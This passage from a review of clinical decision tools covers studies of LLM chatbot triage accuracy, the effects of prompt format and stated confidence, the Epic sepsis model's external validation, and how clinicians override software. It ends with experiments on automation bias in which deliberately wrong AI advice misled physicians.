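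| How the case was put | How the model answered | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | A letter | 82% | 17% |
| Original wording | In its own words | 81% | 35% |
| Patient's language | In its own words | 79% | 50% |
| Patient's language | A letter | 84% | 21% |

With the same models, cases and facts, the rate of missed emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. When the models answered in prose, two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges, converting each main recommendation into a letter and disregarding any conditions attached to it. For ketoacidosis without measurements, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges often scored this as C, "within 24–48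 hours", which counts as a miss, although a nurse would probably consider the advice sensible.

An earlier experiment by the same team found the opposite effect. The team wrote an asthma case and asked five models about it 25 times in each format. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they answered in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

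Forcing a letter answer can therefore create errors or remove them, and researchers can't correct a published rate for its format without running the test again. Ramaswamy and colleagues reasoned that 52% was probably a lower bound, because real patients give messier information than a vignette does. The effect of format weakens that argument, since real patients can also answer follow-up questions, which the prompt had ruled out. About 60% of the free-text answers in the replication made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and a test that stops after one message can't score what would have happened next.

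The replication did not test ChatGPT Health because the researchers could not access it in Australia. Each format also produced a fresh answer, so a difference between two formats may reflect a real change in the advice as well as a change in the scoring. The researchers accordingly narrowed the claim in the paper's title that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. The phrase now reads "not only model capability".

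### What survives of the ChatGPT Health findings

The prompt's format is unlikely to explain ChatGPT Health's poor performance on the asthma case with measurements, because the six other models received the same prompt and chose the emergency department every time. The patient was breathing fast, with low oxygen, a peak flow (a measure of how hard someone can blow out) of 320 against a personal best of 520, and slightly raised carbon dioxide. ChatGPT Health's explanations included such warning signs but then emphasized that the patient could still speak in full sentences. According to the study log, ChatGPT Health was built on gpt-5-mini, and a larger model might have done better.

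The physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma cases could only go to the emergency department, although the original researchers could cite asthma guidelines in support. A clinician can fairly conclude that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health gave too much weight to one normal sign in a worsening asthma attack, but the study gives no usable figure for emergencies in general.

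ChatGPT Health's over-triage of minor problems has received less attention. When the patient could safely stay at home, it advised more urgent care in 61 of 64 responses if the message contained only symptoms and history, and in 22 of 64 if measurements were added. Most people at home have no blood results to enter, so when a patient with a sore throat comes in because ChatGPT told them to, that advice is weak evidence of serious illness.

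### Details that should not change the advice

Remarks by relatives or friends who played down the symptoms affected ChatGPT Health only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two neighbouring triage levels. Its advice departed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark, compared with 8 of 240 without one. According to the study's abstract, most of the changes were toward less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of 40. In the clear-cut cases, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (15 of 112 responses) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could be chance.

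The remarks therefore seem to have destabilized borderline advice more than they made it falsely reassuring. If the woman had told the chatbot that her husband thought her pain was nothing, a doctor who later read the chat would have reason to give little weight to the choice between two adjacent triage levels.

The researchers found no statistically significant effect of race or gender, but they had too few errors to rule one out. In clear-cut cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17% of responses and other patients in 14%. The data are compatible with Black patients having between half and 7.5 times other patients' odds of being under-triaged.

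Irrelevant test results could also stop ChatGPT Health from showing the crisis-line banner it displays when it detects a risk of suicide. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none when the message also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. In another scenario, adding results raised the count from 7 to 16. The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, so clinicians should not infer anything from its absence.

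### What the patient typed

In all of these tests the chatbot received every relevant fact. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public have to supply those facts. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK, gave each of them up to two of ten medical scenarios, and asked them to imagine being at home with the problem. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain it and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search.

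| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 35% | Under 45% |

The people without an LLM did as well as those with one at choosing a course of action, and had about 1.8 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

Information was lost at two points. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, so participants had not given them some of the facts they needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions. The LLMs suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate.

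Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

All three models are old, and the participants were neither ill nor frightened. A newer chatbot might ask better questions, but it still can't use a symptom that nobody mentions. When the researchers replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients, the LLMs got better results than the real people had, so a developer who tests a chatbot only on simulated patients will probably overestimate it.

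Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, concludes from the two studies that LLMs do well with a classic case presentation and poorly with unstructured or incomplete information. The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggests that incompleteness is the bigger problem. Rewriting the cases in everyday language while keeping every fact lowered accuracy by only three points, and did not lower it at all when the model had to answer with a letter. For the woman with abdominal pain, leaving out the steroids probably mattered much more than how she described the pain to the chatbot.

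### Stated confidence

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that doctors could use a chatbot's stated confidence to decide which answers to follow and which to question. In March 2026, the study tested 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 psychiatric vignettes at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of all answers and in all 23 of these errors.

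"High confidence" accompanies wrong answers as often as right ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 1, and it should not change a clinician's opinion of the advice.

ChatGPT Health gave its confidence as a percentage, which was no more useful. Its confidence averaged 79% when the triage level was right and 76% when it was wrong. This small gap seems to have arisen because the chatbot was more confident about easier vignettes. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared answers to the same vignette, confidence did not predict which ones were correct.

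A chatbot's reasons are more informative than its confidence. In the psychiatric emergencies that chatbots missed, they often described a severe deterioration accurately, then justified a slower response because the patient had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. As in the asthma case, the explanations included the danger but relied on the absence of one familiar warning sign. A psychiatric nurse who reads the explanation can spot this mistake.

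Of the 786 wrong urgency levels the chatbots gave, 97% were too urgent. They were right about only 20% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. An "urgent" rating from a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a psychiatric patient, while a "not urgent" rating deserves more weight. Symptom checkers in 2020 erred about equally in both directions, so a nurse who applied habits learned on one kind of tool to the other would misread its ratings.

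### Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

The same risk score can be much less accurate in one hospital than in another. The disease may be more common in one of them, which a clinician can correct for with the method described earlier, but the patients may also differ in other ways. For example, many patients at a cancer centre have abnormal pulses and blood counts for reasons unrelated to infection, so a score that treats those signs as evidence of infection will raise more false alarms there.

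A patient's score also depends on what the hospital records and when. The invented score from the first section gave a patient with a fast pulse, a raised lactate and a fever a risk of 21%, which is above the 15% alert level. A hospital that measures lactate only when a doctor already suspects sepsis might not have tested the same patient. Its software would treat the missing result as normal and leave out the 1.2 points for lactate, giving a risk of 8% and no alert, although the patient is just as ill. Delays can have the same effect. If a nurse writes observations on paper and enters them two hours later, the software treats the patient as having no fever during those two hours.

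Third, hospitals may define the disease differently. One may count every patient whose bill contains a code for sepsis, while another may count only those whose organs began to fail within hours of an infection. The same 100 patients flagged by a score might include 30 with sepsis by the first definition and 12 by the second, so the score would look more than twice as good under the first.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

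Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, whose software holds the records of a large share of American patients, supplied hospitals with a model that calculates each inpatient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before any independent team had published a large test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Such models are usually judged by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

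At the alert level the hospital used, the results for every 1,000 stays were roughly these:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts were false. The likelihood ratio was about 1.9 for an alert and about 0.8 for no alert. A ratio of 0.8 lowers a patient's risk only from 6.6% to 5.4%, so the absence of an alert gave doctors very little reason to be reassured.

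Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. Another part may come from the data the score uses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only the scores calculated before clinicians suspected sepsis. The model had been picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests they ordered, and it was least useful when a warning could have told them something new.

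The model's performance also varied considerably across nine hospitals in a single American network, and was worse where sepsis was more common and patients had more other illnesses (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023). Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures describe the first version, so they don't show how well a retrained one works. A doctor would need results for the current version from the wards where it is used.

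### Questions to ask about a tool

A clinician who meets a new tool should first ask whom it was tested on and who entered the information. If researchers typed in complete cases, the results are weak evidence of how the tool performs when a patient enters her own symptoms at home. Even a large study of real patients may include only a handful who resemble a given patient. If 1% of 5,000 test patients took steroids and 4% of those had a serious abdominal disease, the study included two such people. Its overall sensitivity is then almost no guide to how the tool performs when steroids hide a fever.

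The date and version matter because a newer model isn't always safer. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots in four product families. The share of psychiatric emergencies recognised rose by 7 and 4 percentage points in two families, stayed the same in one and fell by nearly 4 points in the fourth. An update is a reason to repeat a local check, even if the tool did well last year.

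A tool's error rate also depends on what the evaluators counted as the right answer. Some studies use what later happened to the patient, and others use the opinions of clinicians, who often disagree. The 50 clinicians who rated the psychiatric vignettes agreed with one another in 63% of comparisons. In the audit of difficult answers by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the physician's own choice fell within the official range in 6 of 15 cases. When clinicians disagree this much, some of a tool's counted errors are differences of opinion, so a clinic should look at the actual cases before deciding that the software is wrong.

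The uncertainty in a tool's measured miss rate depends on how many separate cases the evaluators used. If a tool misses none of n independent emergencies, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses about textbook emergencies, which gives a limit of 2.3%. But those responses came from only eight vignettes. If the variants of each vignette add no information, n is 8 and the limit is 31%. The psychiatric study allowed for this kind of repetition, so its 5.5% miss rate has a wide interval, 1.8% to 15.9%, despite 415 trials.

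Researchers can look for misses efficiently by starting with cases that went wrong before. In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, Ilicki, Edman and colleagues (2025) built vignettes from Swedish telephone calls reported to the health inspectorate for triage errors, and had seven physicians enter them into a symptom checker. Such a test can show whether software would repeat known mistakes, but not that it is better than nurses, because the test leaves out the calls that nurses got right.

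A clinic that wants to know what share of serious cases the tool catches among its own patients has to follow up the patients marked non-urgent. Suppose it checks only the 200 patients marked urgent and finds 20 with serious disease. The tool will appear to have caught every case. If there were another 10 cases among the 800 patients marked non-urgent, the tool caught only 20 of 30.

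## What the clinician knows that the algorithm does not

A local check can show how often a tool is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about a particular patient. A clinician who departs from the tool's advice is usually claiming to have relevant information about the patient that the tool lacks. The clinician can be wrong because the tool already has that information, because the information does not predict the outcome, or because the clinician gives it the wrong weight.

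The 61-year-old woman's deterioration score doesn't account for her steroids, which make her normal temperature less reassuring. It also omits her husband's remark that she never complains, though nobody has measured whether such remarks predict a perforation. Steroid use matters, but a doctor who scanned everyone on steroids with a mild stomach ache would be giving it too much weight.

### What the software usually lacks

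*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. It predicts each patient's risk from age, sex, means of arrival, five vital signs, the main complaint and active medical problems, then recommends one of five urgency levels, which nurses can override. The tool's inputs are richer than the answers a patient gives to a website, but they still leave out a lot.

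| Kind of information | Example | Why the software may lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The patient is grey and sweating | Nobody enters it, or there is no field for it |
| Examination | A rigid abdomen | The patient is at home, or the score comes before the examination |
| Change over time | Pain that has spread since the morning | The software uses one set of answers |
| Travel and exposure | Fever after a trip to a malarial area | Many tools don't ask |
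| Medicines | Steroids or blood thinners | The patient forgets them, or the score doesn't use them |
| Earlier visits | Someone who rarely sees a doctor has come twice this week | Another practice holds the record |
| Circumstances | The patient lives alone, an hour from hospital | The developers considered only the illness |

Unlike the other things a clinician knows about a patient, the patient's circumstances often change what is safe to do without changing the likely diagnosis. The gap between the clinician's information and the tool's is smaller when the tool is an LLM, provided that someone types in the facts.

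Clinicians have these facts only if they look or ask. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath*, listened to recordings of 1,833 calls from adults with breathing trouble to two Dutch out-of-hours services in 2020 and 2021. Callers and nurses discussed chest pain in only 46% of the calls, and whether the caller had heart or circulatory disease in half. They discussed a swollen calf, which can be a sign of a clot that may travel to the lung, in 41 calls. Sixteen of the callers turned out to have a clot in the lung. The nurses could have asked about all of this, but a busy nurse following the software's questions may have little more information than the software has.

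### A test for hidden knowledge

A doctor may notice something important that a score leaves out, but use the pulse and blood results so badly that the score is still more accurate overall. Comparing their accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the doctor knows anything extra. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for this extra knowledge. It checks whether doctors' decisions still predict what happened among patients whom the algorithm cannot tell apart.

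They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding from the stomach or bowel. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, black stools, fainting, heart failure, liver disease and the patient's sex. Guidelines suggest people who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers counted a bad outcome if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome.

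| Who goes into hospital | Share admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the physicians chose | 86% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% |

The physicians made the right decision for 55% of patients, and admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right for 66%. But that comparison counts a needless admission and a missed bleed as equally bad. Per 1,000 patients, the rule would have avoided about 110 needless admissions but sent home about 8 more people who went on to have a bad outcome. Whether the score is better than the physicians' judgment depends on how a hospital weighs the avoided admissions against the additional bad outcomes among patients sent home.

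The researchers matched patients into pairs with identical values on all nine inputs. They then repeatedly swapped the physicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs and checked whether the real decisions fitted the outcomes better than the shuffled ones. If the physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, swapping should make no difference on average.

Most pairs can't show whether the physicians chose well, because they admitted both patients or because both had the same outcome. Among 1,000 identical pairs of patients, there were 44 in which only one patient had a bad outcome and the physicians had admitted one and discharged the other. They had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 expected from guessing. So the physicians were using information that the score leaves out, although a simple rule based on the score was arguably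 more accurate than they were.

The researchers' definition of a bad outcome may exaggerate this result, because it includes urgent hospital treatment, which only patients in hospital can receive. Suppose two people have the same bleed, which would stop by itself. The one who is admitted might be treated and count as a bad outcome, while the one at home recovers and counts as a good one. Alur and colleagues reply that a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decided on treatment, and that they counted readmissions. Both reduce the problem, but some of the 42 correct choices may still reflect the effect of being admitted.

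The test also doesn't show what the physicians knew. The researchers suggest they knew which patients were taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not part of the score. If so, a better score could include blood thinners, at least when they are in the patient's record. The finding applies to any algorithm limited to those nine inputs, however sophisticated, but not to software that can use the whole medical record.

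*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a way to decide when to use human judgement, by testing whether it helps predict outcomes among patients the algorithm scores alike. In an invented example, 30% of the patients with a score of 3 whom doctors would admit do badly, compared with 8% of those they would send home. Among patients with a score of 9, the figures are 61% and 60%. The doctors' opinion helps predict who will do badly at a score of 3 but adds almost nothing at 9. The paper reports that human judgement could improve predictions for some identifiable cases even where algorithms did better on average. A hospital could look for such groups in its own records, provided that doctors noted their opinion before they saw the score.

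### Radiologists given the patient's history

In the X-ray experiment described earlier, in which an algorithm's predictions did not help radiologists on average, Agarwal and colleagues also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The algorithm used only the image. If an image shows a cloudy patch on a lung, which could be fluid, pus or blood, knowing that the patient has a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

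Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' probability estimates 4% closer, on average, to the judgment of the specialist panel used as the standard. This gain is modest, and the panel had also seen the history, which may have made agreement easier. The history had about the same effect whether or not the radiologists also saw the algorithm's predictions.

Seeing the algorithm's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the algorithm's by 18%. But the radiologists gave the algorithm's evidence an estimated weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own reading, when correct updating would give both a weight of 1. They also ignored the overlap between the two sources, so they could under-react to a prediction and still end up further from the truth.

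Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, a radiologist estimates a 30% chance from the X-ray, and the algorithm's prediction is 25%. Because 25% is above the usual 10%, the radiologist treats it as further evidence of the condition and, with the weights above, raises the estimate to 39%. Yet both estimates came from the same image, and neither was higher than 30%. Similarly, in the experiment, radiologists' estimates rose on average when the algorithm's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

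The researchers also calculated that a formula combining each radiologist's reading with the algorithm's prediction could reach an area under the curve of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the algorithm alone. The radiologists therefore knew things that could have improved on the algorithm, but most of that benefit was lost when they combined the two themselves. Results also varied a lot between radiologists, and 48% did better with the predictions than without them.

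### General practitioners and cancer risk scores

Clinicians can disagree with a risk score even when they have no information beyond what was used to calculate it. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022) gave 157 English general practitioners (GPs) 20 vignettes about possible bowel cancer. The GPs estimated each patient's risk and said how likely they were to refer the patient urgently. They then saw an estimate from QCancer, a British risk calculator that was not named to them, and could revise both answers. The vignettes were built from the symptoms and risk factors that QCancer uses, so the GPs had no extra clinical information.

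The GPs had overestimated the risk, relative to QCancer, in 70% of their answers. Seeing the score changed their inclination to refer 26% of the time, but they switched between referring and not referring only 3% of the time. They moved their risk estimates much further:

| Change in inclination to refer | GPs' average first estimate | Average QCancer score | GPs' average revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
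| Towards referral | 12% | 31% | 28% |
| Away from referral | 23% | 3.5% | 8% |

The GPs may have had reasons other than stubbornness for making so few reversals. NICE, England's guideline body, based its referral advice on a 3% risk of cancer, so a GP who lowers an estimate from 23% to 8% still has a reason to refer. The odds of GPs changing their inclination were also about three times as high when they had underestimated the risk as when they had overestimated it. One GP wrote that a low score didn't really influence the answer, but a high one did.

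The share of decisions consistent with the 3% threshold rose from 63% to 68%. The patients were fictional and had no outcomes, so these figures measure only agreement with the score's estimate. Telling half the GPs how the developers had built and tested the algorithm made them like it more but had no detectable effect on their decisions.

A later experiment looked at why GPs who agree about the risk may still disagree about referral. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, gave nine of these cases to each of 200 GPs. After seeing the score, the GPs kept their referral answer 75% of the time and their judgement of the risk 65% of the time. GPs were more likely to refer if they saw more benefit to patients in being referred, or if they thought missing a cancer much worse than referring someone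 needlessly. The score did not significantly weaken the influence of these values.

Such preferences seem fairly stable. In the same group's earlier research, 165 GPs assessed possible bowel cancer and possible upper digestive cancer about a year apart. GPs who referred readily for one tended to refer readily for the other, but those who were good at picking out which patients needed referral for one were not especially likely to be good at it for the other.

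A low threshold for referral can easily be mistaken for clinical intuition. Asking the GP to estimate the probability of cancer helps to distinguish the two. A GP who accepts the score's estimate of 2% and refers anyway is using a lower threshold, and should defend it by pointing to what the patient wants or how bad a missed cancer would be. If the GP thinks the true figure is 10%, they should be able to say what they know that makes it higher.

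### How often nurses and doctors change the urgency

When clinicians change the software's urgency level, they lower it more often than they raise it, as in the English 111 calls described at the start. In the Dutch calls that Spek and colleagues studied, nurses lowered the level for 18% and raised it for 12%, often after asking a supervising GP. This is what one would expect if developers make the software cautious and leave clinicians to correct it.

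The Dutch changes made surprisingly little difference. The researchers later obtained each caller's diagnosis from their own GP, and 305 of the 1,833 had a life-threatening condition, such as heart failure or severe pneumonia. The software alone had marked 170 of these people as urgent, a sensitivity of 56%. After the nurses and GPs changed 553 of the software's recommendations, 165 were marked as urgent (54%), a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity rose from 61% to 65%, which meant about 63 fewer urgent responses to people without an emergency.

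These are net figures, so some nurses may have caught serious illness that the software had missed while others downgraded patients who were seriously ill. Some changes also moved a patient between two urgent levels or two non-urgent ones, which the measure doesn't count. But although the nurses could hear the callers breathe and ask them anything, their overrides as a whole didn't find more emergencies.

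Experienced doctors may add more. Nurses on a telephone line run by the Mayo Clinic's health system in the American Midwest could ask an emergency physician for a second opinion on the software's advice. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15,196 such consultations between October 2020 and July 2024. The physicians agreed with the software in 56%, lowered the urgency in 34% and raised it in 10%. They rarely spoke to the patients themselves, so they relied mostly on experience and what the nurse told them. They also had to consider local circumstances. If the software's advice was to see someone within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the physician had to choose between the emergency department and a longer wait.

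| Physician's decision | Went to an emergency department within 72 hours | Of those, sent home from it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the urgency | 32% | 92% |
| Raised the urgency | 73% | 88% |

About 2.5% of all patients in the first group went to an emergency department and had an outcome other than being sent home, usually admission, observation or transfer. In the second group it was about 8%, so the physicians seem to have sorted patients in the right direction. However, their advice also affected who went to hospital, and a patient who stays at home can't be admitted. Fogelson and colleagues did not study deaths or missed diagnoses, so their results can't show that lowering the urgency was safe.

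More medical training doesn't guarantee safer triage. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners*, a Danish study of 1,294 recorded calls from 2016, a panel of physicians found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of calls handled by GPs, compared with 3.7% of those handled by nurses using decision-support software. The nurses over-triaged more often. The two groups differed in both training and software, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference, but it casts doubt on the idea that a doctor's extra knowledge reliably makes up for having no prompts.

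### The Dallas Ebola case

In September 2014, Thomas Eric Duncan flew to Dallas from Liberia, where an Ebola epidemic was under way. Five days after arriving, on the night of 25 September, he went to Texas Health Presbyterian Hospital with a fever and abdominal pain. A nurse asked about travel and recorded a vital fact, that he had come from Africa. His temperature reached 103°F (39.4°C) during the visit, according to the timeline the hospital later gave Congress. Staff discharged him in the early hours with antibiotics.

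He came back by ambulance on 28 September, tested positive for Ebola two days later and died on 8 October. Two nurses who had looked after him caught the virus and survived.

In a statement on 2 October, the hospital said that nurses and doctors used separate parts of the electronic record, and that the travel history did not automatically appear in the doctors' part. The next day it withdrew this explanation, saying that the travel history had been available to the whole team, including in the physician's workflow. Daniel Varga, its chief clinical officer, told a congressional hearing on 16 October that the hospital had made mistakes and had failed to recognise the symptoms as Ebola.

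These accounts don't show whether the doctor overlooked the travel history or read it and gave it too little weight. Either way, the hospital had the information and its first decision didn't reflect it. Malaria also causes fever in people arriving from Liberia, so Ebola may not have been the most likely diagnosis. But a missed case could kill the patient and infect others, while isolating him for a test would have done little harm. If missing a case is 200 times as bad as isolating someone needlessly, isolation is worthwhile once the chance of Ebola is above about 0.5%.

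In the Dallas Ebola case, the patient's recent travel was already in a computer, though people often cite travel as something a clinician knows and software doesn't. A simple rule that flagged fever after recent travel from Liberia could have alerted the doctor. The hospital said it had since moved the travel question to a part of the record that nurses and doctors shared, and had added a specific reference to the regions with Ebola. One case doesn't show how often recorded facts go unused, but it does show that an override policy can't assume that what staff record will influence the decision.

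### Telling a sound override from an unsound one

A sound override rests on a fact that the clinician can name and a colleague can check, as with Meehl's broken leg. The tool must not have used that fact already, either directly or through something closely related. There should also be some reason, from research or well-understood physiology, to think that the fact changes the patient's risk, and the change has to be large enough to cross the threshold for acting. Here is how several reasons for scanning the woman despite her low score compare:

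| Doctor's reason | How good it is |
|---|---|
| She takes steroids, which the score doesn't use | Strong, because the doctor can check it and its effect on fever is well known |
| Her abdomen is rigid | Strong enough to justify a scan without the steroids |
| She climbed stiffly onto the trolley | Useful support, but weaker if the score already reflects her pain |
| Her pulse is fast | Poor, because the score has already counted it |
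| Her husband says she never complains | Weak as evidence, but a reason to examine her again |
| "I would rather scan at 2% than miss one" | A different threshold, which may be defensible but isn't knowledge about her |

The same standards apply more strictly when a clinician wants to lower the urgency. A patient sounding cheerful is a poor reason to cancel an urgent assessment. Learning that the fast pulse the software counted came from a faulty monitor, and that the repeat reading was normal, is a good reason because it corrects an input.

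Consistency is another useful check. A doctor who overrides the score because this woman takes steroids should be willing to do the same for the next patient who takes them. If the doctor mentions steroids only when already inclined to scan, the steroids are probably an excuse for a decision made on other grounds. The doctor can also ask what finding would have changed the decision. If a soft abdomen and a normal scan last week would have made no difference, the override doesn't depend on the evidence.

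Clinicians who override a score should write down why, along with their own estimate of the risk, before they learn the outcome. A department can then run a simple version of Alur and colleagues' comparison on its own overrides to see whether patients whose doctors cited steroids did worse than others with the same score. If they did, the department should ask for steroid use to be added to the score, so that accounting for it doesn't depend on a doctor remembering to ask.

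## Whether clinicians notice wrong advice

A doctor has to suspect that a score is wrong before overriding it for a good reason. The steroids justify scanning the 61-year-old woman, but a doctor who sees a score below the alert level and moves on to the next patient may never ask about them. Researchers have studied how often clinicians miss such errors, mostly by giving them deliberately wrong advice. This advice misled many clinicians, including very experienced ones, but most of the experiments can't show whether those clinicians would do better with no advice.

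### Early studies and explanations

For *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt searched the literature in healthcare and other fields, including aviation, and found 74 relevant papers among 13,821. Goddard's thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), describes the review in more detail, including four healthcare experiments that compared people given wrong computer output with people who did the same task without it. Three used computer readings of electrocardiograms, and the fourth asked nurses to find errors in drug orders for children. Participants made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with the wrong output and in 172 of 407 (42%) without it, so wrong output caused about 12 extra errors per 100 cases. Goddard pooled the studies and estimated that wrong output raised the risk of error by 26%, with a confidence interval of 11% to 44%.

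Goddard also describes four studies in which clinicians answered a question, consulted a computer and then answered again. Across the studies, they changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. But in one study they changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 12% of cases and did the reverse in 6%. In another, their accuracy rose from 29% to 50%, even though 7% of answers changed for the worse.

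Researchers have offered several explanations for why people follow wrong advice. One is limited attention. Goddard cites evidence that a heavy workload or time pressure makes people rely more on software, although one study found that harder tasks made them more careful. Trust also matters, and in one experiment physicians were more likely to accept a computer's advice when they were less confident in their own diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, suggests that clinicians can also anchor on the software's answer, starting from it and deferring to it when they disagree.

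According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The paper adds that the effect is reportedly strongest when the system's advice is that a case is normal. All of these conditions could apply to a doctor looking at a reassuring score in a busy emergency department.

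Alberdi (2009) argues that the errors may often come from the ordinary difficulty of making decisions under uncertainty rather than from laziness, and that they depend on the case, the person's skill and the design of the software. The distinction matters because a doctor who never examined the abdomen needs a different remedy from one who examined it carefully and still wasn't sure.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

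In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians diagnostic advice about chest X-rays and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate by a similar amount whichever source they thought it came from. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) note that sizeable groups of both radiologists and less specialised physicians repeatedly followed the wrong advice.

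In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published a study of 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Sánchez describes the design. The researchers had made up the suggestions, which named a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

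| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms for which the system's suggestion was wrong. This drop in accuracy is large, but it might be smaller in practice, because no patient's care depended on these readings and the radiologists had just seen the system get ten cases in a row right.

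Jabbour and colleagues tested how clinicians responded to a biased AI model and whether explanations helped. Their study, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, ran from April 2022 to January 2023 in hospitals in 13 American states. Hundreds of clinicians read vignettes about patients with sudden breathing failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two vignettes unaided, as a baseline, and others with an AI model's predictions. Some of these predictions came from a model that the researchers had systematically biased, and some clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

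| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard predictions | 75.9% |
| Standard predictions with explanations | 77.4% |
| Biased predictions | 61.7% |
| Biased predictions with explanations | 63.9% |

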